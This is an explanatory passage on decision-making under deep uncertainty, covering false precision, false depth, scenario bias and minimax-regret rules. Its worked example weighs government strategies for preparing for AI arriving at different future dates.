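Planners who put a question on the wrong level choose the wrong method. **False precision** means treating a deeply uncertain question as if its odds were known, which leads to a plan that suits only one forecast. British officials, for example, expected a pandemic, and influenza topped the government's list of risks from 2008 to 2020. As Mengesha and colleagues recount, the government's preparations didn't allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, so its response to Covid-19 was ineffective.

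False precision can also lead planners to overlook a danger. Britain's security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that officials expect to occur less than once in 100,000 years. To apply the second limit, officials need a probability for the kind of new risk that is hardest to quantify.

**False depth** is the opposite mistake, in which planners discard odds they could have used. If New York's fire department had decided that fires were unpredictable, it would have sent equally large crews to the two Bronx alarm boxes described earlier, although its records showed that building fires were far likelier at one of them. In the payoff example, a government with good evidence that early arrival has only a 5% chance would lose 19 points if it chose the split for having the smallest regret. The first minister would lose the same amount under the crash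 programme, so excessive caution can do as much harm as excessive confidence.

Opponents of a policy can also overstate uncertainty for political reasons, attacking the forecast behind the policy instead of the policy itself, even if it would be sensible under most other forecasts. A claim that nobody can know the odds deserves as much scrutiny as a precise probability.

The usual objection to methods for deep uncertainty is that the results depend on which futures the analysts include. The American government once planned for national emergencies using 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, and this skewed the list of capabilities it developed. Mengesha and colleagues concede that their own scenarios fit a world of rapid AI progress better than a slow one. They also acknowledge that the choice of scenarios implicitly gives some futures more weight, but adding explicit weights would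 bring back the forecasting problem they wanted to avoid.

Rules based only on the largest regret give the same recommendation when somebody adds near-copies of a future, but one extreme addition can reverse it, even if nobody has shown that the added future is at all likely. Suppose an adviser adds a future in which AI takes 50 years to arrive. Institution-building would then score 120 points, the split 50 and the crash programme 0. The split's largest regret rises from 30 to 70, so institution-building, whose largest regret is 60, becomes the safest choice by this rule.

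A planner can handle this with the threshold test described earlier. If the other three dates keep their 50:30:20 proportions, institution-building has a higher expected value than the split only when the 50-year future is more than about 12% likely. A government that is confident the chance is below 5% can leave that future out. If the evidence allows anything from 5% to 30%, the government should include that future in the analysis and look for a plan that does better in it.
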